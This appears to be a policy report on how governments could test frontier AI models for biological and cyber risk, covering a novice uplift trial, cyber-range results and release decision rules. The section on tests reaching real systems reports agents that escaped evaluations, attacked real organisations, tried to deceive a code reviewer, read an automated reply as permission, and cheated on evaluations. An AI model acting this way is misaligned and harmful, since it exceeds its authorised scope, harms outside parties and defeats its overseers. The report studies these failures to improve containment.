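*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of AI help for novices. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

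For eight weeks from 26 June 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy served as a stand-in. The researchers counted three tasks as the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two were a preliminary exercise in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

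Several features of the design guarded against bias. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across groups, so the assessors did not know whose they were. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began and its statistical plan before anyone saw the results by group, which stopped it from picking a flattering measure afterwards. It lowered the passing level for virus production after the trial ended, but also before seeing the results by group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders that each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

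| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row shows the outcome the team had registered, and it gives no evidence that the models helped. Participants with a model did better at growing cells, though the difference among all participants fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended regularly, it was significant (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

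Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five in one statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill and in the tasks' difficulty. The model estimated a 1.42-fold increase in the chance of success at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The estimate for the whole core sequence was slightly lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the typical-task estimate across the three core tasks is not a valid way to estimate the effect on the sequence, since it would give 1.42³ ≈ 2.9, which is above the top of that interval.

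The researchers also tracked how many people completed each of 22 intermediate steps. At 21 of them, the share was larger in the group with models. These 22 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 22 separate experiments would be, because the same people appear at every step and someone who never starts a task misses all the later steps.

### Why the result settles neither safety nor danger

The gap between 5.2% and 6.6% is a difference of one participant. If one more person had finished in the group with models and one fewer in the other, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and journalists might have reported that AI helps novices build viruses.

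The trial was too small for such rare successes. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other would complete the core sequence. With the success rate that actually occurred, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three. The usual approximation gives an idea of the numbers needed. To detect a rise from p₁ = 6.6% to p₂ = 13.2% in a one-sided test, with an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

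n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 250

people. That makes 500 in total, more than three times as many as took part.

If 1,000 novices tried the core sequence with only the internet, the 6.6% completion rate suggests that 66 would finish. With a model, the estimated interval implies that between about 45 and 155 would finish. Models could therefore reduce the number of people who finish or more than double it, and a policy that is sensible in one case could be reckless or needless in the other.

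There are further reasons not to be reassured by the result. The trial tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, which are old by August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic regards Opus 4 as not capable enough to help a skilled user meaningfully with dangerous biological research, and says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. However, Anthropic applied stronger protections when it released Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education, a concern the trial neither confirms nor refutes.

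The participants may also have got less from the models than they could have. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact sequences or materials, and novices would struggle to notice these errors. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more because they ask better questions. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the cell task, although it could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

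The trial is no stronger as evidence of danger. The 1.42 estimate comes from an analysis the team designed after seeing how few people had finished, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory. They did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so even those who completed the core sequence did not show that they could carry out a whole project. The clearest gain was in growing cells, a routine laboratory skill.

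The study gives officials a rough ceiling. For novices using mid-2025 models, an increase of more than about 2.6-fold at a typical task looks unlikely. The results are also a reason for caution about expert judgement. In a companion survey, specialists and practised forecasters expected 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Both estimates were too high. The team also found growing cells much easier for novices than expected. A biological review that relies on experts to guess which step is hardest should check those guesses in a laboratory where it can.

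### Trials with newer models

No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. The closest is a planning study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) by Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection tested whether novices got more help from its Beam model than from Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available, in writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Assessors checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. The study involved no laboratory work and covered only one pathogen.

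Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, while acknowledging that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those limitations support only the weaker conclusion that the study was inconclusive. The study also lacked a third group with only internet access. Without one, it could not have detected uplift if both models helped novices equally. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

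The latest evidence consists of very high scores on written and computer-based tests, while the laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year older. Officials can't assume that uplift rises in step with test scores. Novices made large gains on computer tasks in one study but small, uncertain gains on laboratory tasks in another. The studies used different tasks and participants, so the size of that difference is unclear.

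### Judging what remains uncertain

Test results alone don't establish the level of risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines what developers' biological tests imply about it. At its simplest, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success would do. A trial with novices measures part of the second factor. If a model raises the chance of success by 40% and doubles the number of attempts, expected harm rises by a factor of 2.8, but the trial would detect only the 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success.

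Reviewers should therefore report a range, say which steps they could not test, and distinguish finding no uplift from ruling it out. Google DeepMind allows for some error by setting an alert threshold below its critical one. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical one, and that the company took precautions anyway.

Someone other than the developer should check the judgement, and a public summary is often not enough for this. The public version of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, includes a fully redacted appendix. A reviewer who can see only the published text has to take the redacted material on trust.

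SecureBio, an outside organisation, has reported on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The LessWrong reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cite SecureBio's report as a model for outside assessment, in which the assessor would see all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. They wanted the same for Mythos 5.1. Working only from public evidence, they agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no outside assessment of its biological and chemical risks.

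A case outside biology shows that an external reviewer with access to unpublished material can inform the public by disagreeing openly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the February report's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR, which still concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

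Such reviews depend on terms that the reviewer can defend. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses its funding. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help an attacker, and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. A government could adopt these terms for its own contractors, but it would still face the limits listed in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*: access differs between developers, companies often set the scope of the testing, and they are not obliged to act on what evaluators find. SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations for every model it buys or deploys, which would cover many developers without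 a general licensing law.

### Fitting a slow trial into a 30-day review

Hong and colleagues' trial started in June 2025 and their paper appeared almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026, whereas a biological review added to Executive Order 14409 would probably have to fit the order's 30-day limit. Models can also be replaced before a trial ends. GPT-5 came out while the trial was running, and the team gave it to participants for the last two weeks. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July and announced a new version of Sol for ChatGPT in August, so an eight-week trial begun on release day would have ended after the model it tested had been superseded.

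Continuous trials on models already on sale can still inform a 30-day review if testers also run quick tests on each of those models. When a new model arrives, reviewers run the same quick tests within the 30 days and compare its scores with those of the models in the trials. SecureBio's week of testing GPT-5.5 suggests that the knowledge and agent tests would take only part of that time. The rest could go to expert red-teaming on the steps where the new model has improved most.

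Suppose the model from the last trial solved 50 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 tasks, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7. If a new model solves 55, officials can't distinguish it from the old one and could provisionally apply the trial's estimate to it. If the new model solves 80, they should record that the trial no longer covers it, stop relying on the trial's upper limit, and give the model priority for the next trial.

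Each new model must be compared with the model from the trial, not with the last model that passed, because small gains could otherwise add up unnoticed. Developers withdraw old models, so access agreements would have to keep the trial's model available to testers.

The weakest part of this method is the link between scores on quick tests and uplift. A single trial provides only one data point, so governments would need several trials, with models of clearly different ability, to learn whether novices succeed more often with higher-scoring models. The quick tests would also have to be hard enough to separate the best models, which rules out many of the knowledge questions that those models now answer better than every expert.

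Trials could become faster too. Much of the delay comes from recruitment, ethical approval and analysis, all of which a permanent laboratory with an approved protocol could shorten. Its staff could report to officials within weeks of a trial's end instead of waiting to publish a paper. Recording how far each participant gets, as Hong and colleagues did, provides more information than counting only those who finish. A study of a single task might then fit into a month, though it would reveal little about the steps it left out. Each study would also need new novices, because participants gain laboratory experience during a trial.

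## Assessing cyber risk

A cyber review can be more direct than a biological one because testers can let a model attack an entire network built for the test and record how far it gets. In a fixed order, officials define the attacker and the target, choose tasks, set the tools and the computing budget, run each task many times, compare the results with those of human experts, and report them with their uncertainty. They also have to keep the model inside the test environment, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testers all failed to do in 2026.

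### The attacker and the target

A useful definition of a cyber risk covers the attacker's skill and money, where the attack starts, and the kind of network under attack. A criminal who gives an agent a target and a few hundred dollars of computing time poses a different problem from a state team that directs the agent hour by hour. The starting point matters because breaking into a network from outside and taking it over from inside are separate tasks, and a model may be good at only one of them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in UK AISI's newest test gave models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The next version of the test will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

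Officials also have to decide whether to test the model alone or with a person. UK AISI did not measure how much the models in that test could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Measuring that would take a trial with human participants, as it does in biology.

### From single exercises to simulated networks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden data. UK AISI has 95 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

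Scores on these exercises have risen quickly. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. The scores are less useful for ranking the leading models. In a later comparison covered by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores is larger, though UK AISI may have used somewhat different tasks each time.

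A real attack links many steps, so small differences in reliability per step have a large effect. If an agent completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time, independently and without retries, it finishes all 32 in about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it finishes in about 72%. A model that gains a few percentage points on single exercises could therefore complete almost four times as many attacks.

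To measure this, UK AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best documented, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from first exploration to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can score a run that stops partway.

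In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it includes progress made in failed runs. But the steps aren't equally hard, so completing 22 of 32 doesn't mean the model was 69% of the way to a successful attack.

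Cyber ranges still contain weaknesses planted by their designers. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, avoids this with a suite that sets security objectives on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvement at the three lower difficulty levels and no success at the highest, which the company calls Elite, so the suite can still measure improvement in later models.

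### Tools and computing budget

For The Last Ones, the agent had standard security-testing software and up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so its score is a lower bound on what it could do.

UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its narrow exercises. The small budget understates what models can do, but it keeps results comparable over time. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a trend. A government needs a small fixed budget for measuring the trend and a large one for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold. If officials used the small budget for the threshold decision, they would clear some models that an attacker with more money could use to do serious damage.

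The large budget has become affordable. On UK AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI says it has also released a tool that keeps running each task only until the estimate is precise.

People still need to review what the models did. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and automatic scoring may give a model that found a shortcut the same credit as one that carried out the attack. Finding a shortcut can be evidence of skill, but officials need to know which skill they measured.

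### Repeated runs and a fixed threshold

In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as in April. Ten attempts are too few to establish an improvement from that result alone, but the newer version is probably better, since it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

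The table adds exact binomial 95% confidence intervals to UK AISI's published counts. Each interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
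| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlap doesn't prove that the two success rates are the same, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both versions had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

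If the government restricted every model that finished at least half of its ten runs, it would clear the April version and restrict the May one, although both intervals include 50%. It would also wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of 60% about 17% of the time, and wrongly restrict one with a true rate of 30% about 15% of the time. With 40 runs and a threshold of 20, these error rates would fall to about 7% and less than 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 40 runs would cost about $6,700, a small amount for a decision that could delay a major product. Failed runs may cost more because they can use up the whole budget.

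Officials could instead restrict any model unless the upper end of its interval lies below the threshold, so that uncertainty counts against release. A model that fails all ten of its runs still has an upper limit of 31%, so clearing it under a strict threshold would take many more runs. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra before the model's release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities, which is a lower bar than showing that the model had them.

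The threshold may need to be well below 50%, because an attacker whose agent succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But that holds only if a failed attempt doesn't make later ones less likely to succeed, and on a defended network a failure may alert the operators.

### Why an undefended range can overstate success

The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. Suppose an agent could always finish the 32 steps if nobody interfered, but each step carried a 10% chance that defenders would notice and expel it. It would finish only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 2% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. A range without defenders gives no information about which detection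 rate is closer to the truth. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to.

The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. This range has stronger security controls, including automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted route to success. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

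Some features of the test made success easier than it would be on a well-run live network. Zero Energy had no security staff, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. UK AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing time, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results.

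Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that it gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that these models can defeat technical controls, but it shows very little about whether they can avoid detection by people. To measure their ability to avoid detection, a government would need ranges with defenders who respond during the attack.

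### Human experts and the pace of change

Scores from different cyber ranges have no common unit. The time a human expert needs for the same task can serve as one, but it is imperfect because models struggle with some quick tasks and easily finish some long ones. UK AISI has timed people on more than a third of its narrow tasks and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest.

The institute uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

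In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

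The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and few people have been available to be timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the small budget, so the test can no longer measure how much more the model could do.

The revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months means that governments have to renew their tests more often. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. Suppose the hardest task in a new test is four times as long as the current horizon. The horizon would reach that length after two doublings, which take 16 months at the old rate and about nine and a half at the new one.

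Building a test takes up much of that time. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon slightly more than doubles over those five months. Yearly revision is therefore too slow for cyber. Officials should review the tests at least every six months and start building a replacement while the best models still fail the current one. They also need tests of intermediate difficulty. Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can't rank two models that finish every run.

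Tests can also lose value when their answers become public. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses known software flaws, and OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data. The company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Evaluators can update such a test quickly because researchers keep publishing new flaws, but it covers only one part of an attack.

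Governments can also use results on closed models to anticipate what open models will be able to do. In July, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by months, and officials should use that time to prepare defences.

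### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI has published some of its cyber work jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. In July 2026, their preliminary assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The partnership dates from 2024, when CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

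Joint work lets two governments check each other's methods, which is valuable when test results depend so heavily on the settings. They should first run the same protocol separately and compare results, because a single joint run can't show whether another team would get the same score. A published protocol also helps outsiders more than the classified American benchmark can. Officials could keep the individual tasks secret and still publish the number of runs, the computing budget, the starting position and the interval around each score.

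### When tests reached real systems

An agent that can break into a realistic network may also be able to break out of one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations. In an August investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month.

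Anthropic disclosed later in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

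A small oversight can direct an attack at a real target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation built around a fictional company. The designers believed the company's name was unused, but it matched a real internet domain.

UK AISI's own incident is the most relevant to a government process. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times across seven models, and its *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

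UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no model broke out of the test environment. The access was meant to let agents download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. The institute had judged it acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring raised the alert, because the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran. Some task instructions were also wrong, which led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. These errors don't fully explain what happened, since some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

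The written limits were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. UK AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the internet against real people. Test instructions should make clear that everything not listed as a permitted target is out of bounds.

Clear limits on which systems a model may attack help, but they do not always prevent unauthorised attacks. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no connection to live systems. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After the testers rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack on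 simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A review should therefore include a person who can answer such requests, or an automatic reply that refuses them.

These percentages don't predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. But the tendency varied greatly between models under similar conditions, so a tester can't assume that containment good enough for one model will hold for the next.

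### Containment as part of the protocol

UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments. It could then resume most of its work. The interruption lasted about two months, twice the maximum access period in Executive Order 14409. A repeatable process needs a rule that either extends the review after such an interruption or moves it to another approved facility. Otherwise, a containment failure could let a model reach the market without a complete test.

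The protocol should make containment a condition for starting a run. Someone other than the test's designer should confirm that internet access is blocked or justified in writing, that names and addresses in the simulation don't belong to anyone real, and that the task has a permitted solution. During the run, a monitor must be able to stop the agent immediately. After an incident, officials need to know whom to notify and who can authorise a restart.

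Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, although a real attacker could look up documentation and download tools. Testers can reduce the difference by loading tools and reference material in advance, but they may not foresee everything a capable agent would use. They should then treat the score as a lower bound, which is still better than risking an attack on a live system to get a higher score.

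Testers also have to protect what the models discover. While OpenAI was testing Astra on the 20 recent flaws, the model found and used two previously unknown ones. A government that runs such tests will sometimes acquire working attacks on software that people use every day, so it needs secure storage for the transcripts and a fixed deadline for telling the software's maintainers about the flaws.

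## From findings to mitigations and release decisions

Executive Order 14409 lets officials test a model and compare it with a threshold. A covered model goes to the government for up to 30 days and then to trusted partners, but no published rule governs its release after that. A decision rule must specify a short list of outcomes, the evidence each one requires, a deadline and a way to correct mistakes. It must also account for mitigations, because a dangerous capability poses less risk if safeguards hold or defenders have time to prepare.

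### Five outcomes

De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five determinations, each with a written rationale tied to published standards. A closed list would prevent officials from inventing terms for a single company, as they did when negotiating the return of Fable 5. The table follows her list and adds the evidence each outcome should require.

| Outcome | What the developer may do | Evidence officials should need | When it ends |
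|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Offer the model to everyone | Scores clearly below the threshold, from tests that drew out the model's full ability | At the next scheduled screen |
| Release with conditions | Offer it to everyone with named safeguards | Scores near or above the threshold, and tests in which the safeguards held | When the safeguards change or fail |
| Staged release | Offer it to vetted users first | Scores above the threshold, safeguards too weak or too blunt for general use, and defenders who can use a head start | On a stated date |
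| Bounded delay | Wait | An open question that a named test can answer in a stated time | When the result arrives, or at the time limit |
| Restriction under a named law | Only what the legal order permits | Severe harm that no milder outcome would prevent, shown to the standard in the statute | When the developer meets written conditions |

More burdensome outcomes generally require stronger evidence. Bounded delay is an exception, since it denies everyone access because of an unanswered question. This is tolerable only because the delay is short. Officials who can't justify a restriction may be tempted to keep renewing a delay, so the rule should allow at most one renewal.

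Conditions and staging stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, so officials can realistically only delay or restrict the release of an open model above the threshold. In the United States, the first four outcomes would depend on the developer's consent, and the fifth would need a statute outside the executive order.

### When time runs out

De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case showed nobody had defined when the order's 30-day period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires. She wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

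A default to release gives the government a reason to staff its reviews properly. Without that default, an office could block a model by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. Delay also matters more now that companies release models faster. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up about 60% of a 49-day gap.

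The argument for holding a release by default when its review is unfinished is that releasing it would put an untested model on the market, whether or not the developer caused the delay. A company could use up the review period by supplying access late or answering questions slowly. A containment failure could also close the test facility, as happened to UK AISI's highest-risk cyber work for about two months.

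The better default depends on the threat. Suppose another month of testing would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, with a 5% chance of revealing a danger that changes the decision. Holding the model is then worthwhile if the harm avoided in those cases averages more than $500 million ÷ 0.05 = $10 billion. A 1% chance of a pandemic costing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, which would justify holding the model. Cyber damage of $2 billion would not justify it, even if the damage were certain.

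A sensible rule would start the review period when testers have working access to the model and pause it while they wait for something the developer must provide. Officials could extend the period once, by a fixed number of days and with written reasons. When the period ended, a model that runs only on the developer's servers could go on sale even if the review was unfinished, because the developer can still withdraw it. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would have to wait until the review was complete. Congress would have to pass a law to make a hold compulsory, as it has for the deadlines in foreign investment review. Until then, officials could ask developers to accept a hold when they join the voluntary framework.

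### Reasons and appeals

A developer can correct a problem only if officials describe it. De Mooy proposes giving the developer a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with only narrow redactions for national security, and a specified way to get any restriction lifted. The June letter to Anthropic included none of these. The explanation should also identify the version tested, the settings, and the result that would have changed the decision, so that officials can use it as a precedent.

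De Mooy also wants appeals to go to a different government authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lacks this separation because the NSA Director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees.

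Such a centre could rerun a disputed test for an appeal. Speed matters more than elaborate procedure in an appeal, because a developer that wins after three months may already have lost most of what it wanted. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so for now developers could appeal only if the agencies let them.

Developers will appeal only decisions they think are too strict, and nobody has a commercial reason to appeal when officials clear a dangerous model. The rule should therefore let another agency, such as CISA for cyber or a health agency for biology, demand that officials reconsider a clearance.

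### Cyber filters and account checks

Cyber requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders both ask a model to find a flaw and show that it is exploitable.

Developers deal with this by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals use the company's models for legitimate work without certain safeguards. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. These checks add information that a filter can't get from the wording of a request, but they can fail if an attacker steals an account or a vetted employee misuses one, so developers still need to monitor verified users.

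### Project Glasswing and the time needed to patch

Project Glasswing offers the best public evidence on whether early access helps defenders. In the project's first month, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

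Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's count of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
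| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same patching rate, clearing that backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some reports are duplicates or false alarms and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. But some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

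Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as the totals suggest. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and reports known exploitation of only two. VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 in Anthropic's headline count. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

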